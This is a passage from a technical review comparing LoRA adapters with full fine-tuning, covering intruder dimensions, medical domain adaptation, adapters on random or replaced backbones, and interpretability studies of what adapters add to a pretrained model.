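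The largest independent comparison found that LoRA did slightly but consistently worse than full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. LoRA never reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning in 72 matched comparisons, but at rank 64 it achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 helped a little, and raising it to 128 hardly helped further.

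This is close to what we would expect if training only elicited what the pretrained model already had. That explanation is plausible because a language model wrote each training answer and revised it until an automatic evaluator accepted it, so the answers probably contained little that such models could not already produce. The gap also shrank with model size, from about 0.012 bits per token at 0.6 billion weights to 0.004 at 32 billion. Larger models may have had less to learn, but their adapters were also larger, which could explain some of the change.

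LoRA can also match full training when the material is new. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training Google's Gemma-3-1B on newer text and testing it with questions about events before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. LoRA modules of low rank did slightly worse than full training, while those of higher rank matched or slightly exceeded it. The pretrained model could not already contain facts about the later events, so matching full training here means the adapter had enough capacity to store them.

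Learning rates may account for some of the gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning in other studies. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two methods on recognising unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning did better at the learning rates fixed in advance, but LoRA was 3.4 percentage points below its result at its best rate, while full fine-tuning was only 0.2 below. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly reports that many variants designed to improve on LoRA do about as well as the original once each has a suitable learning rate.

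Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, nevertheless found a large gap with little data. They trained Qwen models on simulated conversations in which a customer-service agent follows a flowchart, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated new conversations from 1 to 5. On task success for a 14-step travel-booking procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 and LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, lowest at the highest rank, 128. For a 55-step insurance procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA at most 2.10. GPT-4.1 also rated full fine-tuning higher throughout, but by a smaller margin, with 4.17 against at most 3.33 on insurance.

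Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedures do not fit into low-rank updates, because the best rank-128 approximation would capture only about half of the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights. But as Biderman and colleagues pointed out, a high-rank solution does not rule out a low-rank one. The LoRA modules are also unlikely to have run out of space, since a 14-step flowchart takes few bits to describe and even the rank-16 module had 13 million weights.

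The training settings are a more likely cause. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, while Biderman and colleagues had to lower theirs at rank 256 to keep training stable. Dennis and colleagues also report training the LoRA models on travel booking for 20 passes through the data, although the loss on unseen conversations began to rise after the third. For full fine-tuning, they kept the version with the lowest loss on unseen conversations.

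They reply that LoRA cannot have trained too little, because it reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on unseen conversations (0.81 against 0.89). It may still have trained too long. The result also shows that a model can predict text better and still behave worse, which is a problem for comparisons based on loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that, among models trained by the same method, those with lower loss tended to do better work, but LoRA and full fine-tuning may not behave equally well at equal loss.

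### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently, even when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to compare the patterns in weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning left the strongest patterns nearly unchanged, but after LoRA, some of the strongest patterns resembled none of the original ones. The researchers called these "intruder dimensions".

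To find them, they take the ten strongest patterns of the trained matrix and compare each pattern y with every pattern xᵢ of the original matrix. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The pattern y is an intruder dimension if

cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every i

where ε is a threshold that the researchers vary. In LLaMA2-7B they found intruders at ranks up to 256 but none at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

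Xie and Alanwar (2026) propose in *The Intruder Threshold* that an intruder appears when the strength of an update in one direction exceeds a threshold that depends on the layer's original weights. LoRA can cross this threshold because it concentrates its change in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its change so widely that it stays far below. The paper's formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of layers.

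Intruder dimensions are a cause of forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues took LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 LoRA module for mathematics and cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original patterns of similar strength made the forgetting worse. The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA module into the model before starting the next task. Intruders accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

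Matching scores therefore do not show that LoRA and full fine-tuning stored or elicited the same things. On MNLI, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64 scored within 0.7 percentage points of full fine-tuning, but they differed in their strongest patterns and in how much they had forgotten.

An intruder is a new direction in the weights, but it need not contain new knowledge, since adding a strong enough random vector to a matrix also creates one. The learned skill seems to depend on intruders to a degree that varies with rank. In the mathematics experiment, the same cut to 30% lowered accuracy by 15% at rank 16 and by 0.1% at rank 256, so part of the smaller module's learned skill evidently depended on the intruders.

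*VeFA* (2025) criticises the use of cosine similarity because a network can compute the same function with its internal units in a different order, which would make identical patterns look unrelated. This matters less when comparing a fine-tuned model with its own pretrained version, since fine-tuning has no obvious reason to reorder the units. In the experiments, weakening intruders also changed the model's behaviour, an effect that doesn't depend on the choice of similarity measure.

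### Medical models and their base models

Comparing a specialist model with the general model it came from shows how much the domain training added, whatever the training method. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which their developers had trained further on material such as PubMed articles, clinical guidelines and medical questions. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because using a single prompt for all of them can make medical training look more useful than it is.

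Most of the medical models did not consistently beat their base models. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better on questions about clinical notes in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. After both models were also trained on each test's questions, the medical models were ahead by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge but showed no significant overall gain on clinical notes.

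Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have strong medical knowledge, perhaps from the same texts used in the medical training. A medical adapter would then have little to add, and detaching it would leave most of the competence in place. But prior knowledge would explain why a medical model only matched a general one better than it would explain why a medical model did worse. Where the medical model did worse, the extra training had probably damaged something, such as its ability to follow instructions or read unfamiliar notes. That damage could also hide new facts the model had learned.

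Newer medical models do better. *Medmarks* (2026) compares six of them with general counterparts and reports gains on most of its datasets. These gains may not all come from medical knowledge. Baichuan-M2, for example, had a win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. But its developers had also trained it to reason at length, which the Qwen version in the comparison does not do.

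*MedMeta* (2026) helps to separate knowledge from skill by testing how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many medical studies. When the models had to work from memory, AI judges rated Google's MedGemma significantly above Gemma, its general counterpart. When the prompt supplied source material, neither experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. Evidently, Gemma could combine the evidence about as well as MedGemma, and medical training mainly improved recall, either by adding facts or by making existing ones easier to retrieve.

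Domain training may add more when the general model has seen less of the domain. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. An AI judge's preference for the trained models' answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. The difference just missed statistical significance, but it appeared in five of the six models that allowed the comparison. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while ratings for factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training.

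A model can therefore sound like a specialist well before it has learned the facts of the field. Learning the facts in this case took billions of tokens of raw text, and in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA had fallen clearly behind full fine-tuning by 4 billion tokens of training. A LoRA module for German medicine could easily pick up the field's style but would probably need a high rank to learn the facts as well as full fine-tuning does.

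## What happens when the backbone is random or replaced

The experiments so far varied the adapter, the training data or the training method. Changing the backbone tests its contribution more directly. A network with random weights has no skills to elicit, so if an adapter works on one, the skill must have come from training the adapter. Researchers have also moved trained adapters to newer or different backbones to see whether the skill transfers.

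### Adapters on random backbones

Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, trained LoRA modules on backbones that had never learned anything, a method they call LottaLoRA. A random number generator fills each weight matrix, and these weights stay frozen. The same starting number, or seed, always produces the same weights, so anyone with the seed can rebuild the backbone. For an input h, each adapted layer computes

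βW_seed h + (α/r)BAh

Here W_seed is the random matrix, BA is the usual LoRA product, and β is a trained number, starting at 1, that sets the strength of the random part.

Across nine benchmarks, Hazan and colleagues report 96% to 100% of the performance of fully trained networks while training 0.5% to 40% of the weights. The tasks include recognising handwritten digits, classifying molecules and controlling a simulated running robot. Rank-1 modules scored 0.832 at predicting which intensive-care patients would die, compared with 0.836 for full training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

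For most of the tasks, the comparison model was the same network trained from scratch on the same data, so it had no pretraining either. The result therefore shows that adapters can replace much of the training for a single task, but not that they can replace pretraining. Some of the tasks also need only a small network. When Hazan and colleagues shrank the fully trained intensive-care network to about 1/42 of its size, it still scored 0.831.

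On two of the nine benchmarks, the adapted model kept some pretrained parts. One of these benchmarks was sorting photographs of flowers into 102 kinds, with 2,040 training images. The adapted image model scored 94.5%, compared with 96.8% for full fine-tuning, but it used parts of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With an entirely random backbone, the score was 54.3%. The paper is inconsistent about which pretrained parts were kept. The set-up section says that random matrices replaced the attention and MLP weights, but the analysis credits the learned attention weights.

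### What else LottaLoRA trains

Besides the LoRA modules and β, Hazan and colleagues trained other parts depending on the task: the output layer, the normalisation parameters and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token). This matters most for their language models, which they trained on Wikipedia articles.

The largest of these models has 1.2 billion weights. With rank-8 modules on a random backbone, it needed 5.70 bits per token to encode its training text, compared with 4.55 after full training. It typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the fully trained model did. This is well outside the range of 96% to 100%. Part of the gap comes from the settings, since the modules covered only the attention matrices and left the MLP matrices random. In a smaller model at rank 32, changing the constant that scales the LoRA product saved about half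 a bit per token.

Hazan and colleagues say that they trained only 0.31% of the large model's internal weights. That figure counts the 3.6 million weights in the LoRA modules but leaves out the 53 million in the embeddings, which bring the total trained to 57 million. The researchers also argue that a large random backbone makes each trained weight more useful, because this model did better than a fully trained model with 2.4 million weights. But a fully trained model with 30 million weights, embeddings included, needed only 5.42 bits per token. On this evidence, it is better to put the trained weights in a small ordinary model.

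### When an adapter depends on random weights

On handwritten digits, the random backbone was unnecessary. Rank-8 modules scored 96.3% on average when every backbone weight was zero, and between 95.4% and 96.8% with random weights. Hazan and colleagues also trained modules on a random backbone and then deleted the backbone, and the score was again 96.3%, so the adapter and the other trained parts contained everything needed for the task.

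Hazan and colleagues nevertheless think that training uses the random weights, because β stayed above zero in every network with a fixed backbone. This is weak evidence, since β in the language models barely moved from its starting value, ending at a median of about 0.91.

Another experiment shows more clearly that an adapter can depend on its backbone even when the backbone holds no knowledge. Hazan and colleagues trained a single module with three random backbones, using the digits 1 to 3 with the first, 4 to 6 with the second and 7 to 9 with the third. When attached to any one of them, the trained module recognised 97% to 99% of the digits used with that backbone and misclassified the others. The module had learned to respond differently to each backbone, although none of them contained information about digits.

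Redrawing the random weights during training also sharply lowered scores at low rank. Rank-2 modules normally scored 92.6% on the digits, but only 41.5% when the weights changed several times within each batch. On the simulated robot, using new random weights in every pass through the data lowered the score from 61 to 4 at rank 1, but only from 94 to 93 at rank 32. Full training scored 92. At rank 32, β dropped almost to zero, so the network had learned to work without the random matrices.

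These results make any test that swaps the backbone harder to interpret. An adapter may fail on a new backbone because the old one held the knowledge, or only because the adapter was fitted to the old backbone's weights, even if those weights held none of the knowledge.

### A false sign that storage needs pretraining

Tests on a random backbone can also underestimate how much an adapter can store. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng trained the same rank-16 LoRA module to memorise random tokens on three backbones with 2.2 million weights each. One backbone was pretrained on Wikipedia text, one was pretrained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and one had random weights. The module stored 2.80 bits per trained weight on the first backbone, 2.13 on the second and 0.71 on the random one.

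This looks like evidence that an adapter needs pretrained features to store information. The real cause was the scale of the model's outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of a token = e^z ÷ the sum of e^z over all tokens

A token's probability gets close to 100% only if its score is far above all the others. In the random backbone, the frozen output layer could give a token a score of at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. Since e^3.8 is about 45, the token's probability could reach only 45 ÷ (45 + 2,047), or roughly 2%. Even if the model always ranked the right token first, it could cut the loss per token from 11 bits to only about half that. The pretrained backbones had learned larger output weights, which allowed scores of about 18 and 27 and probabilities near 100%.

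Tan and colleagues then added a single trained number that multiplies all the scores. With this addition, the module stored 3.23 bits per trained weight on the random backbone, compared with 2.96 on the Wikipedia backbone and 2.69 on the symbol backbone. Four other LoRA modules also stored more on the random backbone than they had on the Wikipedia one. An adapter on a pretrained backbone may store less because it first has to override the backbone's wrong predictions about random tokens.

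In its language models, LottaLoRA trains the embeddings, which also serve as the output layer. If they had been frozen, random backbones might have wrongly appeared nearly useless.

### Why broad skills still depend on pretraining

An adapter can thus store random data, or learn to recognise digits, without help from pretraining. But when Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a language model with random weights, it still solved almost no school mathematics problems. These findings are compatible because the tasks have different requirements.

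Memorising random tokens requires no generalisation, and the digit dataset contains enough examples to teach the whole task. A set of mathematics problems doesn't contain enough text to teach a network English, arithmetic and the everyday facts that the problems assume, so the backbone must have learned these in pretraining. Similarly, 20 photographs of each kind of flower are enough for a network that has already learned to process photographs, but a random network reaches only 54% accuracy. Capacity probably didn't limit the random network, because accuracy with the pretrained parts was about the same at rank 1 as at rank 64.

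*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) shows theoretically that the closer a frozen model already is to the desired model, the lower the rank LoRA needs to reach a given performance. In the paper's experiments on language-understanding tasks, adapted RoBERTa did far better with pretrained weights than with random weights at the same rank.

Training adapters on partly trained backbones shows when in pretraining a model acquires the knowledge a task needs. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained adapters for 17 tasks on 15 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. After only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, adapters raised accuracy on three text classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On science and expert questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer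 until pretraining reached about 105 billion tokens.

The tasks and the method were the same at every stage, so the improvement must come from the backbone. Some of it may come from learning the test format, because a model must learn to match an answer with its label before the test can measure its knowledge.

Gröger and colleagues also compared LoRA with a simpler adapter that adds one fixed vector per layer regardless of input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the backbone. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, rank-8 LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, while the fixed vectors managed 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the fixed vectors managed 38 to 41. LoRA apparently had to teach part of this skill to the early backbone, whereas fixed vectors were enough to elicit most of it from the later one. An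 adapter's role can therefore change from teaching to eliciting as pretraining continues, even if the task and the score stay the same.

### Old adapters on an updated backbone

When a company updates its language model, the adapters that customers trained on the old version may stop working well. If the new backbone has the same shape, the company can attach an old LoRA module to it unchanged. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ReLoRA* with a module trained for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They updated Llama-3.1-8B in four steps by training it on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news. At every step, the updated model did better with the old module than without it, but worse than the original model had done with the same module.

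The module worked best after the fourth update, so the damage did not simply grow with the number of updates. The fourth update used news, which may have helped because news resembles Llama's original training text.

A drop like this is weak evidence of how much the module holds. In another test, Xu and colleagues updated the backbone with general instruction data, then attached a module trained before the update to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Accuracy was 35.6%. Multiplying the module by 1.9 and the backbone update by 0.6 raised it to 77.2%, about as high as a newly trained module scored. The old module evidently still contained what it needed for the task, but its effect was too weak for the updated backbone. Part of the gain may also come from undoing some of the update.

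It is less clear what the module contained. Without a module, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.2% on MMLU in these experiments, barely better than guessing among four options. The instruction-tuned version scored 67.7% in the study by Pletenev and colleagues, so the base model probably contained many of the answers but did not output them in the expected form. Much of what survived the update may therefore have been the answer format.

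Further training removed most of the difference between old and new modules. Across six tasks, modules trained from scratch on the updated backbone averaged 88.8%, and old modules with further training averaged 89.2%. *ReLoRA*'s method, which first searches for the best strengths and then trains, reached 89.9%. Its main advantage was speed. It reached 91% accuracy on MNLI in 8 hours, while training from scratch took 71. The researchers updated the backbone with rank-64 LoRA, which changed it much less than a new generation of a model usually differs from the last.

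### Moving the weights to a different model

Often the old module's matrices do not fit the new backbone at all. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade from Qwen3-1.7B to a model with fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three out of every four layers, and a larger vocabulary. Transfer methods deal with this by either converting the weights or training a new adapter to imitate the old model.

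Researchers first developed weight conversion for diffusion models, which generate images. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter during training so that it can only strengthen or weaken features the backbone already has. Corresponding layers in different versions of a model are strongly correlated, so the method can map such an adapter from one version to another without retraining. Images from the new model showed the visual style the adapter had learned on the old one. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the method to ordinary LoRA modules. It splits the update into a part that acts within the backbone's existing patterns and a part that acts outside them, and maps each part to its counterpart in the new model.

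*LoRA-X* succeeded with an adapter that could not add new features, which suggests that these styles required none. If so, the adapter only elicited the styles, at least in backbones as closely related as two versions of Stable Diffusion.

In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried weight conversion between language models from different families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each weight matrix, the method uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest patterns in the old and new backbones. It then calculates a transformation to align them and projects the old LoRA update onto the aligned patterns. The conversion takes about 20 minutes on one GPU and uses no training data.

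Xia and colleagues report that converted modules improved on the plain models by 0.85% on average, close to the 0.98% gained by modules trained directly on the new model. However, the 16 results in their main table average 0.67% for converted modules and 1.32% for trained ones, so conversion lost about half the gain. Two results, both on difficult school science questions, account for 80% of the converted modules' total gain. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, trained modules gained 2.5% and converted ones less than 0.1%.

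The trained modules added so little here that there was little to transfer. A simpler method that only resizes the old matrices, without lining up any patterns, did almost as well on the easier science questions (83.2% against 83.3%). Neither result shows that weight conversion can carry knowledge from one model to another. A list of invented telephone numbers would be a better test, because the new backbone could not supply the answers itself.

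### Retraining on generated data

*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) trains a new adapter on the new backbone without carrying over any weights. The new backbone receives five examples of a task and generates more questions of the same kind. A filter discards questions that look too unlike the original training data. The old backbone, with its old adapter, answers the remaining questions, and the new adapter is trained to reproduce those answers. For most tasks, 250 generated examples were enough.

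The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the old backbone was Gemma-2B and the new one was Gemma-7B. BBH is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, and MBPP consists of short Python programming problems.

| Test | Old backbone with adapter | New backbone alone | New backbone with new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.8 | 37.8 | 43.6 |
| MMLU | 42.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| MBPP | 41.1 | 37.9 | 50.0 |
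| GSM8K | 14.9 | 40.6 | 44.6 |

The new model outperformed the model it had learned from on all four tests. It solved 45% of the mathematics problems, compared with 15% for the old model, so most of this skill probably came from the new backbone. The gain was smallest on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning on this test, which also fits the view that the old adapter contained few facts to transfer.

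The type of adapter made little difference. With trained prompt vectors as the new adapter instead of a LoRA module, the new model scored 44.0% on BBH, slightly higher than with LoRA. Prompt vectors can store far less than a LoRA module, so the new model probably had little to learn.

The choice of questions mattered more. In a transfer from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, the new model scored 37.9% on BBH without an adapter and 43.4% with the transferred adapter. Training on the old model's output for random Wikipedia text gave 37.3%, no better than having no adapter, and training on the five examples alone gave 39.8%. The new model therefore needed training on the task itself, not just general imitation of the old model. But Wang and colleagues did not include a control in which the new backbone trained on its own answers, so it is hard to tell how much the old adapter's answers contributed.

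Retraining of this kind can transfer a rule or a habit, but it transfers a stored record only if the generated questions cover it. Suppose an old adapter holds the invented telephone list and the new backbone sees five of its 1,000 entries. The new backbone would then generate questions about names that aren't on the list, the old model would answer with made-up numbers, and nearly all of the original list would be lost.

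Personal adapters raise this problem in practice. *Heirloom* describes a design in which the vendor first trains an adapter on public examples, such as films with tags, and the phone then trains it further on the tags its owner has chosen. The new backbone may already be able to tag films, but it can't already contain one person's habits. If the phone has not kept the owner's choices, the old adapter is the only record of those habits, and the new model has to learn them from the old model's answers.

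## What inspection of adapted models shows

Researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, to see what an adapter and its backbone each contribute. They ablate (switch off) part of an adapter and measure what the model can no longer do. They patch activations, copying them from one model into another, to see whether a behaviour transfers. They also look for interpretable directions, which are patterns of activation that respond to something a person can name, such as a minus sign or a word of doubt.

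If an adapter only elicits knowledge the backbone already has, the adapted model should compute its answers in much the same way as the backbone, whereas teaching it new knowledge should add something to that computation. It is often hard to tell whether a change inside the network is such an addition or just a greater reliance on something the backbone already had.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 activations

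For *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA module on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. At rank 1, matrix A reduces the input to a single number for each token, and B adds a fixed pattern to the output at a strength set by that number. The module adapts three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers, so 448 numbers per token determine everything it adds.

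The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Backbone | With LoRA | Attention part ablated | MLP part ablated | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 59.1 |

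The module recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In mathematics, the MLP part accounted for most of the effect. The difference between the parts was small on GPQA-Diamond, where ablating the attention part removed 72% of the gain and ablating the MLP part removed 83%. These losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the two parts must depend on each other.

Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the text on which each of the 448 numbers was largest. One was largest on the word "Wait", and another on the position numbers in the names of molecules. About 22% had a single clear meaning, roughly the same share as among the backbone's own MLP neurons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Applied to all 448 numbers together, it produced about 2,000 features,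 of which 62% had a clear meaning. The features responded mostly to mathematical symbols, numbers, formatting and words that mark a turn in the reasoning.

The study shows that a very narrow change can produce most of the gain from this training. It also gives some evidence that the backbone already represented the concepts involved, because A can only pick out information present in its input. However, adapters in earlier layers may have added some of that information.

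But Ward and colleagues assume that the gain was elicited and don't test this. At 2 bits per weight, the module's nearly 10 million weights could store about 20 million bits, and the training set had only about 10 million tokens, so the module's size doesn't rule out learning. Full fine-tuning on the same 1,000 traces may also have taught little, which would make its gain easy to match. They acknowledge that models trained on larger datasets probably learn circuits that theirs lack.

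The meaning of a direction is also uncertain. The researchers tried to steer the model by adding directions to its activations, but saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" repeatedly. The descriptions therefore show when parts of the adapter are active, but not what those parts do.

### Which changes produce hesitation

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, using a fully fine-tuned model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from R1. They added 8,192 small units beside each MLP of the original model and trained them so that the MLP and the units together imitated the corresponding MLP of the reasoning model. Each unit therefore represents a piece of what fine-tuning changed. Adding the units typically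 recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 units by the text that activated them. It classified 48% as general language, 37% as technical content and 8.6% as related to reasoning behaviour. The researchers suggest that the training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning, which would count as teaching. They also warn that the activating text shows when a new computation occurs, but not whether the original model lacked the underlying representation. A unit that activates on chemistry text could supply a missing fact or make the model use one it already had.

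The habit of writing "Wait" was easier to trace. About 5,600 of the 229,000 units produced it. Most of them raised the probability of hesitation words, and the rest responded to the fixed formatting around the prompt. Removing them cut the length of answers by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four tests, but lowered it from 26% to 20% on AIME25. The units that promoted hesitation words relied mainly on the original model's representations. In the cases the researchers examined, no unit seemed to check the answer before the model wrote "Wait". This habit therefore looks elicited, and most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on it.

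Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that LoRA introduces features that the backbone lacks, but the evidence can't distinguish new features from poorly learned ones. The study trained sparse autoencoders on the changes that LoRA modules made to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and compared the resulting features with a published dictionary of the backbone's features. On average, the closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.07. A random direction would also have a closest match of about 0.07, because the dictionary has 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. As with intruder dimensions, a direction unlike the backbone's need not contain new knowledge.

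### The different roles of A and B

In LoRA modules trained on RoBERTa, most of what the module learned about the task was in B, one of its two matrices. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, compared modules from several training runs. When they trained on the same task from different random starting values, the B matrices came out similar but the A matrices did not. When they trained on different tasks from the same starting values, the A matrices stayed similar and the B matrices differed.

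Training only B, with A frozen at random values, worked nearly as well as training both matrices, and better than training A with a random B. This is because A extracts r features from the input, and B maps them to a change in the output. When A is random, it discards part of the input, but activations are redundant, so what remains is often sufficient. A random B limits the correction to r random directions of the output. At rank 16 in a 4,096-dimensional space, these span only 0.4% of the dimensions, so the right correction will mostly lie outside them.

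A simple case shows when a random A loses nothing. Suppose the inputs vary in only r directions, so that every input x equals Fn, where F is a fixed matrix and n is a list of r numbers. If a trained module has matrices A and B, and Q is a random replacement for A, then the new matrix

B′ = BAF(QF)⁻¹

gives exactly the same output, because B′Qx = BAF(QF)⁻¹QFn = BAFn = BAx. Real inputs vary in more directions than this, so a random A usually loses something.

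Freezing A also halves the number of trained weights, so the rank can be doubled without training more weights. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 44.8% with ordinary LoRA at rank 32 and 46.5% with a random frozen A at rank 64. Training A is sometimes worthwhile, however. In summarising news articles from the XSum collection, training both matrices at rank 8 scored 43.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, while training B alone at rank 16 scored 42.9. Training A probably matters more at rank 1, where a random A would give B only one arbitrary mixture of the input. That may be why the A matrices in the reasoning adapter had interpretable directions even though A hardly changed in RoBERTa.

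The success of a random A suggests that most of the analysis of the input happens in the backbone. The adapter could still hold new knowledge, because a random A can give each name in the invented telephone list a different set of r numbers, from which B could learn to produce the right digits.

### Where in the network adapters act

*L2-LoRA*, an AAAI conference paper by Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), traces general knowledge mainly to a model's lower layers, those nearest the input. It uses causal tracing, which adds noise to the input, restores the original activation at one point in the network, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. Restoring lower layers had the largest effect in Llama2-7B, but the effect moved towards higher layers in versions fine-tuned for mathematics or code.

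This is weak evidence about where a model stores knowledge. Restoring an early activation repairs the damaged input before the later layers use it, so lower layers may score highly even if the knowledge is in higher layers. The training experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained LoRA on a few layers of Llama2-7B at a time, using mathematics questions, and tested each resulting model on MMLU and on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems.

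| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest two | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Highest two | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Lowest six | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest six | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Changing the lowest layers damaged general knowledge and brought little benefit, while changing the highest layers improved arithmetic at almost no cost. Ordinary LoRA does not follow this pattern by itself and makes substantial changes in the lower layers too. *L2-LoRA* therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

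loss + η × (s₁‖ΔW₁‖² + s₂‖ΔW₂‖² + …)

Here ‖ΔW‖² is the squared size of a layer's update, η sets the overall strength of the penalty, and s scales it for each layer. The value of s is 1 in the lowest third of the network, falls through the middle third and stays low in the top third.

With this penalty, Llama2-7B scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA and 66.5% for full fine-tuning, although the figure for ordinary LoRA comes from another paper. The evidence that the method preserves knowledge is weaker. After training on common-sense questions, the older Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with the penalty and 23.1% without it. But it had scored only 29.8% before training, and guessing gives 25%, so it had little measurable knowledge to preserve. After two further rounds of training on other tasks, the scores with and without the penalty were almost the same.

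Finding that adapters work best in the higher layers would not show whether they add knowledge or elicit what the model already has, because a module there could either store a new answer or make an existing one more likely.

### Early evidence that fine-tuning reuses circuits

Two early studies found that fine-tuned models largely kept using circuits from pretraining. A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, a task in which the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some heads locate the right object and pass on its position, and others use this position to fetch the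 object's name. The 72 heads alone reached 66% accuracy, the same as the whole model.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy to 82%, whether it used LoRA or trained all the weights. The original 72 heads alone reached 73% in the LoRA model and 72% in the fully trained one, and each group of heads kept its role. The fine-tuned models' own circuits were larger, with 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. When the researchers took the outputs of the name-fetching heads in a fine-tuned model and patched them into Llama-7B, Llama-7B performed as well as the fine-tuned model. Evidently, the two models represented the information in compatible ways, and training had mainly improved a step that the pretrained model already performed.

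The study shows reuse of a skill but gives little evidence about facts, because the answer was always in the prompt. An adapter that had memorised the telephone list would probably also reuse the backbone's heads for reading names and writing digits, even though the numbers were new. Prakash and colleagues also left every MLP layer in place without tracing what each contributed, and adapters stored the most in the MLPs in the capacity tests.

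Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, proposed that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small Transformer that had been trained mostly to count the letter *a* so that it would count the letter *b* instead. In the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. When the learning rate for fine-tuning was low, removing only 5 to 15 neurons afterward restored the model's ability to count *a* and destroyed most of its ability to count *b*.

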